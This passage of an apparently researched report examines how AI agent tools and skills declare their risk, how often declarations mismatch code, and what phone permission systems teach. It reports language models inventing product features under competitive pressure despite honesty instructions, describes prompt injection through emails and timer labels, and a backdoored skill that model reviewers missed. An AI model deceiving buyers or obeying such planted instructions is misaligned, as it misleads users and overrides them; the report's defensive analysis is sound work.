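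How hard it is to check a label depends on the tool. When a tool runs on the user's machine from public code, a reviewer can compare the code with the label, so the label is closer to Grossman's apples. When it runs on the author's server, outsiders may see only its replies, so the label is closer to cheap talk. The difficulty also depends on the type of harm. A user may notice that a read-only tool has deleted a file, but is much less likely to notice that it has sent a copy somewhere.

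### Reputation, repeat customers and liability

Authors who expect to stay in business have more to lose from a low label. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises a model from Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), in which sellers keep quality high because they expect to profit from future sales. In the example above, an author who expects to make $200 a month from a tool for two more years could lose $4,800. A low label then stops being profitable when p is just over 1%. An author who gives the tool away has no sales income to protect, although a good reputation may matter for other reasons, such as finding work.

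Reputation can also make discovery less likely, because people check trusted sellers less. If a well-known author has $5,000 at stake but only a 0.5% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $25, which is still less than the $50 gain from understating the risk.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, built this effect into a simulated market where language models wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features in 63–80% of listings despite an instruction to be honest. The platform could not see the truth, only complaints, some of them mistaken. A penalty proportional to complaints therefore hurt honest sellers, and it was too weak against trusted ones. The researchers replaced it with

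P = c(1 + λr) max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The platform doesn't penalize complaint rates up to τ, about 7.5% in the experiments, which protects honest sellers. With λ at about 3.6, the penalty for the same excess complaints is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with a reputation of 0.

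The models invented much less when doing so lost them sales, but only when the system also reminded a merchant, after its score fell, to reconsider what might have caused the loss. Just stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correction. This may matter for tool labels, since coding agents now help to write so many servers. Penalising a false label in a marketplace may have little effect if the agent writing the next version never learns about the penalty. The experiment also relied on misled buyers complaining, which is least likely when a tool does harm that nobody sees.

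Liability works through s instead of L. It makes the author or deployer pay for harm even if nobody checked the label beforehand. Liability helps only if the victim can trace the harm to the responsible party and that party can afford to pay. An anonymous author may be impossible to trace and unable to pay.

### Labels that are too high

Some people have the opposite incentive. A security officer who is blamed for incidents, but not for slow work, gains by rating everything as dangerous. Tool authors may also over-label to avoid blame, or because they aren't sure. Documentation from an IBM project advises them to mark a tool as destructive if they are unsure.

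Erring toward a higher risk label is sensible for a single tool, but across many tools it adds to the needless prompts that teach users to approve without reading. Labelling some actions too high therefore does not make up for labelling others too low. A company could reduce both errors by making the same manager responsible for incidents and delays.

### Carelessness, templates and updates

Many false labels are probably accidental. The direction of the errors can help distinguish these from deliberate ones. Careless authors are likely to err both ways, as Taylor did by leaving harmless tools unlabelled, while authors who want fewer prompts are likely to err mainly towards low risk. Penalties, liability and hosts that give the label less weight all address deliberate under-classification, but they do less about authors who believe their labels are right.

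*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) attributes some mismatches between descriptions and code to imprecise specifications and outdated documentation. It describes a weather tool that also saves the city in the user's history, updates a profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer might consider these actions harmless and not think to mention them. Good intentions also do not guarantee a safer result. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) found that changes made to skills for security reasons rarely reduced their observable risk.

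Giving authors less to fill in is the better remedy for carelessness. StackOne, which sells connectors for agents, computes each action's MCP annotations from its declared effect, such as read, write or delete. This prevents an author from labeling one deletion tool destructive and forgetting to label the next. Someone still has to declare the effect, though, and could deliberately declare the wrong one.

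Copied templates spread one mistake across many tools. Nuxt's documentation provides annotation templates for tools that create, update or delete records, and the update template marks the tool as not destructive. MCP contrasts destructive changes with purely additive ones, and an update that overwrites a customer's address is not purely additive. Developers who copy the template could therefore label such tools below their real risk while following the documentation. Copying may be common. In the random sample of *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), each server had labels on either all its tools or none, which fits defaults better than tool-by-tool judgement. Correcting the template would reduce mislabelling more than pursuing each developer, although existing copies would still need fixing.

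Updates can also make an accurate label wrong. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in its servers' initial versions and deprecated another 22.1%. *SchemaCaps* (2026) looked for updates that let a tool do more while every old call remained valid, so no failed call would alert the deployer. It found them in 20 of 228 pairs of successive releases, spread over six servers. The study was a pilot on popular servers, so it does not give a rate for all tools.

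The same tool call can have a different effect after the server's version changes. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two versions of GitHub's server that both let an agent create a code repository by giving only a name. Version 1.3 makes the repository public, and version 1.4 makes it private. The update was an improvement, but if an operator rolls the server back after an agent has prepared its request, code that should have been private becomes public. Other servers changed behaviour between releases while the relevant part of the tool's definition stayed the same, so a host that compared only definitions would have missed these changes.

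Tying each label to one version of a tool and checking again after each update would remedy drift. It would also catch an author who publishes an honest first version, earns trust and then adds something harmful. It works less well for tools that depend on outside services. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers and found seven tools whose responses had drifted, including a weather forecast and a recommendation service from AWS, while every recorded server version stayed the same. Changing forecasts are harmless, but a reviewer who relied on the version number would also miss a harmful change in the outside service, so these tools need repeated tests of their behavior.

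## What authors declare, and how often it matches the code

Researchers can see what tool authors declare by requesting tool lists from servers. Checking those declarations against the code takes more work, and most studies that try use a language model to do it. The evidence is therefore good on how often declarations are missing, but weaker on how often they are false.

### Annotations in the official registry

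Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, took a snapshot of the official MCP Registry on 27 July 2026 and requested the tool list of every server with a remote address, without calling any of the tools. Of the 9,234 servers they contacted, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools, and nearly all the others failed to connect. They left out another 9,454 servers with no remote address, because listing their tools would have meant running their code.

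Of all the tools, 74.0% had at least one of MCP's four annotations and 61.7% had all four. A single publisher, Pipeworx, supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four annotations on every one. Without Pipeworx, 52.8% of tools had at least one annotation and 30.3% had all four. Pipeworx usually labels its tools as read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open to the outside world. These labels may be accurate for every tool it publishes, but the census did not check them against the code.

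The destructive annotation bears most directly on risk. Authors set it on 65.8% of tools, but it has no meaning on a tool that is also marked read-only. It applied to only 12.9% of tools, with 3.1% marked destructive and about 9.8% marked non-destructive. Excluding Pipeworx hardly changes these shares. So when authors classify a tool that can change things, they mark it non-destructive about three times as often as destructive, which could be accurate because many tools only add things, such as a calendar entry.

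Besides the 3.1% of tools marked destructive, another 26.0% had no annotations. A host that followed MCP's cautious defaults would treat both groups as destructive, which is at least 29% of all tools, or about half excluding Pipeworx tools.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* covers servers that users install on their own machines. Its author drew 400 at random from 7,258 packages of one common type and tried to start each of them once, without supplying passwords or fixing anything. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. Of these servers, 72 had annotations on every tool, 122 had no annotations, and one offered no tools. In the same test on 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers, 41.5% of tools lacked annotations, so studies of well-known servers probably overstate how often server authors annotate their tools.

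A third count, in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools.

| Sample | Tools | Share with no annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers in the official registry | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same servers without Pipeworx | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Hand-picked servers, installed locally | About 200 | 41.5% |
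| Random draw of servers, installed locally | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Third count | 1,856 | 82.5% |

A developer who labels every tool may still label them differently. Among servers in the census that had several tools and at least some annotations, 76.7% used more than one combination of values. But on a typical server that used annotations, one combination covered about four fifths of the tools.

None of these counts can identify a false label. *When Neither Side Confirms* comes closer by having language models read the source code of sampled tools. It estimates that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive annotation nor any confirmation step of their own, although the 95% interval is wide, at 43% to 88%. If every host asked for approval unless a label marked the tool as safe, missing annotations would do no harm, but false ones would still let 5.4% of the study's pairings of a destructive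 tool with a host run without approval. The study also counts sending a message or moving money as destructive, so an author who marks an email tool as non-destructive may just be following MCP's narrower definition.

### Descriptions compared with code

Shi and colleagues checked the descriptions that models and reviewers rely on, not the annotations. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python, and counted a tool as inconsistent if

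F(claimed) ≠ F(actual), or E(actual) ⊄ E(claimed)

F is the tool's function, the task it performs for the user. E is its effects on its surroundings, such as files it writes or data it sends. Any mismatch in function counts as an inconsistency, but an effect counts only if the description leaves it out. So a description that warns of an effect that never happens is consistent under this definition.

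The researchers divide inconsistencies into seven types. Their examples below all concern a tool that searches for local files by name. The last column is an assessment of what each type means for a risk level.

| Type | Example | Does it hide risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | The description also promises to search cloud storage, but the code cannot | Rarely, unless the missing feature is a safeguard |
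| Undeclared function | The code also searches cloud storage | Sometimes |
| Misclaimed function | The code deletes the file | Yes, when the real task is more dangerous |
| Ambiguous function | The description says only "Process local files" | Possibly |
| Undeclared use of resources | The code indexes the whole disk before searching | Yes, though the harm is mostly cost |
| Undeclared change | The code gives everyone full access to the folder | Yes |
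| Undeclared data flow | The code sends the search terms to a remote server | Yes |

To check a tool, a program finds its description and main function, then follows calls into the server's other functions, up to three levels deep, and notes sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives all of this and is asked in one prompt whether the description and code are consistent, and in another whether they are inconsistent. If its answers conflict, it is asked in a third prompt to weigh the reasons for each.

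The wording of the prompt greatly affects how many tools the model flags as inconsistent. The researchers labelled 400 of the real tools by hand and found 197 to be inconsistent. When the model was prompted to look for consistency, it flagged only 97 tools and missed more than half of the inconsistent ones. When it was prompted to look for inconsistency, it flagged about 250, including all 197 and 53 false alarms. The full method flagged 200 and was right about 192 of them. A study that used only one of the two prompts could therefore have reported a rate less than half the hand-labelled one, or well above it.

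Of the 19,200 tools in the full collection, 17,030 had a usable description, and the method flagged 1,907 of them as inconsistent. This is 11.2% of the tools with descriptions and 9.93% of all tools. At least one tool was inconsistent on 35.0% of servers. The real rate is probably somewhat higher. Of the 400 hand-labelled tools, 200 were ones the method had passed, and five of those were inconsistent. If the same proportion holds for all 15,123 tools that passed, the method missed about 380. Adding these and subtracting the false alarms gives roughly 2,200 inconsistent tools, or 13% of those with descriptions. This correction is rough because it rests on only five errors.

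Most of these inconsistencies do not hide a danger. The most common type, at 35.4% of cases, was overclaimed functions, where the description lists a feature the tool lacks. An agent that picks a tool for a missing feature will waste time, but the tool does nothing its description leaves out. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools, which is 2.8% of all tools with descriptions. The remaining 39.8% had undeclared, misclaimed or ambiguous functions, and only some of these would conceal a risk. If they all did, the share of tools with a hidden risk would rise to about 7.2%.

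Some overclaimed functions would add to that figure, because a description can include a safeguard that does not exist. According to its description, one tool requires the user's explicit approval before sending each order to a financial exchange, but the code submits the order immediately. Another is described as running database queries "safely" but runs any command it receives, including ones that change the data. A deployer who believed either description would set the risk level too low. A reviewer therefore needs to separate missing features from missing protections, which the study's categories do not do.

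Annotations would not reveal all the hidden effects either. One tool that supposedly just repeats a message also returns a secret key stored on the server. A read-only label would still be accurate, because the tool changes nothing. Another tool is described as converting PDF files locally but uploads them to an outside company's service. A user with confidential documents would want to know that, whether or not the upload counts as destructive.

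Most of the errors (60.3%) came from the 183 servers (8.3% of the total) that had three or more inconsistent tools. On servers with several inconsistent tools, about two thirds of those tools had the server's most common type of error. Shi and colleagues suggest shared templates and habits as one explanation. If so, correcting a few hundred servers would remove most of the problem, at least among Python servers with public code. The method cannot check servers whose code is private.

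### The pre-approval field in skills

Skills have a different kind of declaration, an optional list called `allowed-tools` in the settings at the top of the skill's main file, `SKILL.md`. The specification defines it as a list of tools the author has pre-approved, although the name suggests that the skill may use no others. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, explain that in at least one major agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, the list removes approval prompts for the tools on it and leaves all other tools available. The setting is still experimental, and only some hosts support it.

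Authors who want fewer prompts can declare less than an MCP tool does in its annotations, but for a skill the incentive is reversed, and they can declare more than it needs. The most useful entry is a shell, since an agent with a shell can read files, send data and run other programs. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 research skills, of which 100 fill in the field and 94 of those list a shell. Skills that run scientific software probably need one, but a host that honours the list may then let the agent run commands without asking, including commands unrelated to the research.

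Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, in July and August 2026. A Claude model read every file in each skill and inferred what the skill could do. Half the listings showed evidence that they could run shell commands, 31% could send data over a network, and 13% could access credentials such as passwords or keys. Few authors declared anything, and only 770 of the 6,061 listings with readable settings (12.7%) used the pre-approval field.

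The researchers compared these 770 lists with the inferred capabilities, using five broad classes that the field can express.

| Result | Listings | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| The list matches | 166 | 22% |
| It only understates | 300 | 39% |
| It only overstates | 147 | 19% |
| It understates one class and overstates another | 157 | 20% |

59% of the lists understated what the skill could do and 39% overstated it. An understated list can mislead a reviewer, but the host still shows its usual prompts for whatever the author left out. An overstated list removes prompts for tools the skill does not need, so it has more effect on what the agent can do unsupervised. Authors tended to leave out shell and network access, the most powerful capabilities, and to list file reading unnecessarily.

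Even a careful author could not have listed every kind of access, because the field has no term for credentials or for environment variables, where programs often store secret keys. The researchers excluded both from the comparison, since otherwise every skill that used them would have seemed to understate its access.

Skill authors on ClawHub used the field more often than those on skillsmp (17.7% against 9.9%), but their lists were also more likely to understate the skill's abilities (88% against 31%). If a marketplace made the field compulsory without checking it, the additional lists might mostly be inaccurate.

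These percentages depend on how the model interpreted each skill. The team also ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox. Of the 770, 91 used at least one capability that the field can express, and 54 of those used one that their authors had not declared. This supports the finding that lists often understate what skills do, although some of the activity may have come from the test agent rather than the skill. Metano Labs, the company that makes the scanner, employs several of the researchers. It keeps its prompts private, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. The sample excludes the most popular skills and those that nobody uses.

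### An audit of 49,943 skills

A larger audit covers almost the whole registry of OpenClaw, an agent platform. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, compared everything that a skill's settings and descriptions declare with what its code and instructions do. They used a list of 29 capabilities, such as deleting files, reading credentials or telling the agent to conceal something from the user. If D is the set of capabilities a skill declares and A the set it actually has, there are two kinds of mismatch:

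U = A \ D (capabilities it has but does not declare)

O = D \ A (capabilities it declares but does not have)

For example, a skill might declare file reading and network access, while its code reads files and runs shell commands. This skill has one mismatch of each kind, because it declares network access it doesn't use and runs shell commands it doesn't declare. Only the undeclared shell commands are hidden from a reviewer.

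The audit used fixed rules to extract capabilities from code and settings, and Claude Opus 4.6 to extract them from ordinary text. It found 250,706 mismatches, about five per skill. About 54% were undeclared capabilities, and the rest were declared capabilities that the skill did not have. Wu and colleagues report that 80.0% of skills had at least one mismatch, but that figure excludes mismatches that fit none of their clusters. The share is 91.0% when those are included and each skill is counted separately.

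The two studies counted mismatches differently, so the gap between their rates doesn't mean that skill authors are eight or nine times less accurate than MCP tool authors. A skill in this audit could fail on any of 29 capabilities in either direction, whereas Shi and colleagues gave each tool a single verdict. A skill is also a whole package, so its nearest equivalent is a server, and 35.0% of servers had at least one inconsistent tool. The audit also counts a capability as undeclared even when a user might think it too obvious to mention. For instance, a skill for editing presentations has to write files, whether or not its description says so.

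Checks on the audit gave mixed results. Two people, one of them an author of the paper, each examined 150 mismatches to see whether the evidence supported the claimed capability. Where both could decide, it did in 88% to 98% of cases, depending on how their disagreements are counted. Two AI models from other companies checked a separate sample of 69 skills and upheld fewer of the claimed capabilities, 74% for one model and 49% for the other. The evidence is weakest for declared but unused capabilities in skills that contain no code. These make up 28.7% of all mismatches and can be checked only against prose. Tools that look for malicious skills have similar trouble. *After the Party* (2026) reports that different scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the cases they should have.

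### Oversight or intent

Wu and colleagues classified 163,754 of the mismatches by cause, attributing 81.1% to developers' oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. They assigned causes using 15 fixed rules and a language model, and nobody has validated the intent labels. If the split is right, better documentation would fix most of the mismatches.

Some of the rules assume that a mismatch is malicious. One treats any undeclared instruction that tries to control the agent as an attempt to hijack it, which probably explains much of the finding that 96% of mismatches in that category were adversarial. Another treats undeclared use of credentials together with an outgoing connection as credential theft. The analysis does not record where the data goes, so a weather skill that sends its user's key to the weather service to log in can be classified as credential theft. The analysis could also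 miss malicious skills. The 81.1% includes 8,004 mismatches that the classifier could not place, and an attacker who declared every capability and then misused it would produce no mismatch.

The direction of the errors is some indirect evidence of carelessness rather than a widespread effort to avoid prompts. Authors who wanted to avoid prompts would overstate a skill's pre-approved tools, but in the marketplace study, lists that only understated the tools were twice as common as lists that only overstated them. The OpenClaw mismatches were split almost evenly between overstatement and understatement. There is no comparable test for MCP annotations, where the incentive is to understate risk, because the large counts did not examine code. Shi and colleagues did examine code, but they looked for inconsistencies regardless of the author's intent.

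Some skill authors may be deliberate attackers, even if most are only careless. One skill in the OpenClaw paper's test set is plainly malicious. Its settings declare only file access, as one would expect of a skill for editing presentations. But one line in a long script contains disguised code that tries every 30 seconds to give an outside computer control of the user's machine. Two Claude models judged the skill safe, and one judged the suspicious functions necessary for editing presentations. A fixed rule for detecting disguised code caught it. The line has since been removed from the skill's repository, and nothing in the file shows whether the skill's author or someone else added it.

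## Mobile permission systems: risk levels set by the platform

On a phone, the company that makes the operating system sets the risk level of most sensitive actions. An Android app must request a permission to read the user's contacts, and Google has already decided how risky that permission is. The app's developer chooses which permissions to request but can't change their levels, so the developer can't understate the risk. Phones have worked this way long enough for the remaining problems to be visible.

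### Android's protection levels

In Google's developer reference page *permission element*, a permission's "protection level" indicates its potential risk and specifies how the system should decide whether to grant it. Three levels cover most permissions. *Resolving the Predicament of Android Custom Permissions* (Tuncay, Demetriou and colleagues, 2018) is the source of the first two examples in the table.

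| Level | What Android does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Grants the permission at installation without asking | Using the internet |
| Dangerous | Asks the user when the app first needs it, and lets the user withdraw it later | Reading the contact list |
| Signature | Grants it without asking, but only to apps signed with the same certificate as the app that defined it | Sharing data between two apps from one company |

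Each level has a fixed consequence, whereas the effect of an MCP annotation depends on the host. The Android Open Source Project requires phone makers to enforce every documented permission, without omitting or altering any. They can add their own permissions, but only under separate names.

Android separates rating an action from allowing it. Google decides that reading contacts is dangerous, and the user decides whether a given app may do it. IAIK's university lecture slides, *Android Application Security I* (2024), summarise Android's security model as requiring the user, the developer and the platform to all allow a sensitive operation.

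The platform rates each permission in isolation, so the levels don't account for some harmful combinations. Because internet access is a normal permission, an app allowed to read the contact list can also send it to any server without another prompt. Android also groups some permissions, so an app allowed to read text messages can receive new ones without asking again. Grouping reduces the number of prompts, but the user grants more than the prompt mentioned.

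*Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) describes iOS as asking the user for permission the first time an app requests one of a handful of data types, such as location, contacts or photos. At the time, Android still showed a list of permissions before installation. Apple chose which data types required a prompt, and its shorter list meant fewer prompts.

### Permissions that developers rate themselves

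Android also has a form of self-rating that closely resembles the labelling of agent tools. When an app offers data or functions to other apps, its developer can protect them with a custom permission and set the permission's level. Google's *Define a custom app permission* gives the example of a developer who wants to control which other apps can open one of their app's screens. The developer defines a permission called `DEADLY_ACTIVITY`, places it in a group for things that cost money and marks it as dangerous. If the developer had marked it as normal, any app that requested it would have received it at installation.

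*Android Custom Permissions Demystified* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) examined 208,987 app files, mostly from 2017 to 2019. About a quarter of the apps defined custom permissions, and together they defined 82,052. Developers had rated 65% of these permissions as signature, 32% as normal and 2.4% as dangerous. Tuncay and colleagues found a higher share of signature permissions, 89%, among 1,308 popular free apps.

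Developers who set their custom permissions to "normal" were probably not being dishonest. A custom permission protects the developer's own app, so a developer who sets the level too low mainly exposes their own data and users. Some developers want to share a function with everyone. Others may not have chosen a level, since Android assumes "normal" when none is given. MCP's defaults do the opposite and treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. Some developers may also have copied their declarations, as up to 16,259 of the apps declared a permission for the same push-notification service.

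A bigger problem was that Android treated these permissions much like Google's own. Tuncay and colleagues found that an attacker could exploit this with an update:

1. The attacker's app defines a custom permission, marks it as normal and requests it. Android grants it at installation without asking.
2. An update changes the level to dangerous. Android keeps the existing grant, so the app now has a dangerous permission that the user never approved.
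3. If the attacker has put the custom permission in the same group as a system permission, such as access to the microphone, the app can obtain that as well without a prompt.

Another attack exploited the names of permissions. Developers could choose any name, so a malicious app could define a permission with the same name as one that protected someone else's app. Tuncay and colleagues used this to read the medical records stored in CareZone, an app with over a million downloads, and to start Skype calls without the user's knowledge. The developers of both apps had correctly chosen the strict signature level, but it did not prevent the attack.

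Google acknowledged that both flaws were severe. In Android 10, it stopped an update from raising a custom permission from normal or signature to dangerous. Li and colleagues then got around the fix with two apps. The first defined a normal permission, and the second requested it. An update to the first app deleted the definition, and a further update restored it as dangerous. The second app then held a dangerous permission that the user had not approved.

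To look for more flaws of this kind, the researchers built a program that tried different sequences of installing, updating and removing apps. It ran 40,195 tests and found 2,384 in which an app gained access it should not have had. They traced these to four design flaws, all of which Google's security team rated high severity.

Google now advises developers against relying on the risk levels they assign to their own permissions. According to its security guidance, normal and dangerous levels on custom permissions "provide little security", because any app can obtain a normal permission by declaring it and many users will approve a dangerous one. Google recommends the signature level wherever possible. This replaces a judgement about risk with a check on who signed the app, which suits a company whose apps share data with each other. A company could similarly let its agents load only tools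 that its own teams have signed, but this check wouldn't help it judge whether an outside developer's tool is safe.

Developers still often make mistakes with Android custom permissions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Bad Development Practices of Android Custom Permissions in the Wild*, checked 83,085 apps from seven app markets and found at least one of nine bad practices in more than 26% of them. The consequences ranged from failed installations to other apps taking over a component. Even a misspelling can expose a component. In Google's example, a developer means to protect a component with `READ_CONTACTS` but types `READ_CONACTS`. Since no app has defined the misspelled permission, a malicious app can define it and gain access to the component.

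Tuncay and colleagues proposed keeping custom permissions separate from system ones and tying each name to the developer who signed the app. Hosts could do the same with tool labels by storing an author's annotations separately from the host's own ratings and never letting one overwrite the other. The update attack is also a reason for hosts to discard remembered approvals when a tool's label changes. Otherwise, if a user told ChatGPT to stop asking about a harmless tool, that approval might still apply however the tool later changed.

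### What users did with the warnings

Even a correct risk level achieves little if its only effect is a warning that people ignore. Until 2015, Android showed users an app's requested permissions just before they installed it, and they could either accept them all or cancel the installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues reported two tests of whether these warnings worked in *Android Permissions* (2012).

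The first study was an online survey of 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps. Each user saw three permission warnings, drawn at random from a set of 11, and answered a multiple-choice question about what each one allowed an app to do. Only 3% answered all three questions correctly. In the second study, researchers watched 25 people install apps on their own phones in a laboratory and then interviewed them. In each study, 17% of participants paid attention to permissions during an installation. In the laboratory study, 42% did not know that the permissions existed.

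The quiz was strict, because a full score required people to distinguish, for example, between reading a calendar and editing it. In the laboratory, 24% of participants showed a competent though imperfect understanding. The researchers initially had the wrong answer for the camera permission, because they had not realised that every app could view and edit the photo library without any permission. Wrong answers to that question therefore reflected how unclear the permission was as much as how well users understood it.

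Some people did use the warnings. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority could protect others by writing reviews. A marketplace for agent tools could collect such reviews too. But reviewers who notice excessive permissions in phone apps have an advantage over reviewers of MCP tools, because Android's list of permissions limits what an app can reach.

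Users also had to judge requests that apps did not need to make. Wijesekera and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Felt and others that used automated analysis of app code to determine which permissions each app needed. Roughly a third of the apps tested asked for more than that. Risk levels set by the platform do not prevent this. Even if Google rates access to contacts correctly, a torch app can still request it for no good reason.

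### How context changes what people accept

Once a user grants an app permission to use a resource, the permission covers every later use, including ones the user would have refused. To study this, Wijesekera and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week. The phones recorded each time an app used a protected resource, whether the app was visible on the screen, and what else the user was doing. They also took occasional screenshots. One was taken while a participant was playing Solitaire and the music app Spotify was scanning for nearby Wi-Fi networks.

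At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants some of these moments and asked whether they had expected the access and would have blocked it. At least 80% of participants would have blocked at least one request, and together they wanted to block over a third of the requests. Their answers depended on how much they cared about that type of data and whether they understood why the app needed it, so they could accept a map app using their location but object to a game doing the same.

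These answers may overstate how often people would refuse in practice. Participants lost nothing by blocking a request after the fact, but a refusal on a working phone can stop an app from functioning. Wijesekera and colleagues mention an earlier system, AppFence, which let users deny data to apps or substitute fake data, and which broke a third of the apps tested.

The phone could not have asked about every request either. The study collected 27 million records, or roughly 100,000 per phone per day. The researchers' long-term aim was to prompt people only about requests that were unexpected, hard to reverse or worrying. They also cite a proposal by Felt and others to grant most Android permissions automatically and prompt people during use for 12 of them, about 16%. Under that proposal, the platform's designers would choose the 12.

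### From one approval to limited approvals

In 2015, Android 6.0 replaced the list of permissions shown at installation with prompts at first use. A person who taps a button to take a photo can more easily see why the app needs the camera. Users could also refuse one permission and keep the app. In 2020, Android 11 added one-time grants for location, the microphone and the camera, and began automatically removing permissions from apps the user had not opened for several months.

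These changes address different weaknesses. A prompt at first use gives the user some context, but the approval then applies in other contexts too. Wijesekera and colleagues questioned whether iOS users would approve later requests as readily as the first. One-time grants limit that problem but require more prompts. Automatic removal ends access that people have forgotten about, and it doesn't affect the user until they open the app again.

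The Felt and Wijesekera studies tested the older system, so they cannot show how well the newer measures work. Prompts at first use may not have made approval a strong safeguard, since Google still warns developers that many users will approve dangerous permissions. One-time grants and automatic removal depend less on the user making a good decision, and both would be easy to apply to agents. A host could allow `delete_file` for one task only, or disconnect a tool server that nobody has used for three months.

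### Agents that act inside phone apps

Google and Apple now let AI agents call functions inside apps, and they have divided the control between themselves and developers in different ways.

On Android 16 and later, developers offer these functions through a system called AppFunctions. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes them as the mobile equivalent of MCP tools. The app acts as the tool server and the operating system keeps the registry. *Build intelligent Android apps* (Weiss, 2026) gives the example of a travel app with a function for recording expenses. When a user asks the agent to record the price of a coffee, the agent finds the right trip and adds the expense without opening the app.

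The developer chooses which functions to offer and describes each one for the model. The sample code includes inputs, outputs and descriptions but no risk level. Google mainly restricts who may call the functions. An app can call its own functions, but it needs a special permission to call another app's. Google says Android grants this permission only to authorised system assistants. Developers who want Gemini, Google's assistant, to use their functions must also register and submit the app to Google. Until the app's connection is published, only chosen testers can use it, and only with the submitted version of the app.

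Android Authority's *Android 16 could give Gemini the power over apps Assistant never got* (2024) reported that an early preview of the design had two classes of system caller and let apps refuse the less trusted one. This choice protects an app from unsuitable agents, but it doesn't distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones made by an agent the app accepts.

Restricting callers also does little to prevent prompt injection. In one of Google's examples, an assistant finds a recipe in an email and adds its ingredients to a shopping list in another app. Whoever wrote the email could plant instructions in it, and an authorised assistant might follow them.

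Gemini can also operate some apps through their screens, in which case the developer has no function to label. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) describes an early version that works with selected food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the US and Korea and requires no work from the apps' developers. Users can watch the agent's progress and take over at any point. Google designed Gemini to alert them before sensitive tasks such as purchases, so Google, as the agent's maker, decides which tasks are sensitive.

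Apple has gone further in setting risk levels itself. Apps offer actions to Siri through a system called App Intents. To make an action available to Siri's model, the developer adopts a schema, Apple's template for a type of action, such as deleting photos or creating a timer. Apple's developer talk *Secure your app* (2026) explains that each schema comes with internal risk data based on its side effects. An action that adopts the schema for deleting photos automatically counts as destructive, and the developer doesn't rate it.

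Before an action runs, the system combines this fixed rating with the current situation. If the combined risk is high, it asks the user to confirm and does not run the action if the user refuses. The fixed rating is not enough even for a seemingly harmless action like setting a timer, because a timer can have a text label, which the model writes. An attacker whose instructions reach the model could have it write further instructions into the label, which the agent would then read when the user next asks for a list of timers. Apple's system therefore asks the user to confirm a timer only in some situations.

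Developers can adjust one part of this, each schema's default rule on whether the action can run while the phone is locked. They can make the rule stricter, but if they try to weaken it, the build fails with a message stating the minimum that Apple allows. Under MCP's cautious defaults, by contrast, a developer's label can only lower the level of protection.

| System | Who sets the risk level | What the developer controls |
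|---|---|---|
| Android system permissions | Google | Which permissions the app requests |
| Android custom permissions | The developer | The level itself |
| Android AppFunctions | No level in Google's sample code; Google limits who can call | Which functions to offer, and their descriptions |
| App Intents with an Apple schema | Apple | Which schema to adopt, and stricter lock-screen rules |
| MCP annotations | The tool's author | All the annotations |

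Apple's arrangement still relies partly on the developer. The schema determines how the system rates the action, but the developer writes the code that runs. A developer could presumably adopt a schema for a harmless action and write code that does something worse, so Apple's rating is accurate only if the code does what the schema describes. Developers who build their own agents with Apple's software also have to choose their own safeguards. In the talk, the engineers add a confirmation step to a tool that orders tea, because it spends the user's money.

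Google and Apple also have an interest in how actions are rated, because each makes both the operating system and its main assistant and benefits when the assistant completes tasks smoothly. If Apple rates an action's risk too low, Siri becomes more convenient. Apple has more to lose than an anonymous tool author if something goes wrong, but it is still rating the actions of its own assistant. Limiting access to authorised assistants raises a separate concern, because it can keep out competing agents as well as dangerous ones.

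### How far the comparison with phones goes

The number of agent tools alone is not a reason to reject the phone model. Android's market had more than 250,000 apps in July 2011, while Android 2.2 had only 134 permissions. The list could stay short because permissions describe resources, such as the camera, rather than what each app does. Similarly, the public tools that Stein counted might need only a modest number of levels for effects such as deleting data, sending messages or spending money.

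Where the tool runs matters more. An Android app without permission to send text messages cannot send them, because the operating system controls access to that function. A tool server on the user's own machine can face similar limits, and *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) adapts Android-style permissions for this purpose. But when `delete_file` removes a file from an online repository, the user's machine only sends a request. It can block the request, but it can't check what the remote server does with it.

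For remote tools, the service that holds the data is in the best position to act like an operating system. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to an account elsewhere. An email service could let an agent's tool read messages but not send them, and would then refuse to send any, however the tool was labeled. This works only if the service offers such narrow rights. It also doesn't help when the tool's author runs the service, because the author then both labels the tool and enforces the label.

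Permissions also control what an app can access better than they control what it does with that access. A map app with access to a user's location may use it for directions or sell it to advertisers, and Android's prompt looks the same in either case. With an agent, the purpose of access can change during the task, for example through prompt injection.

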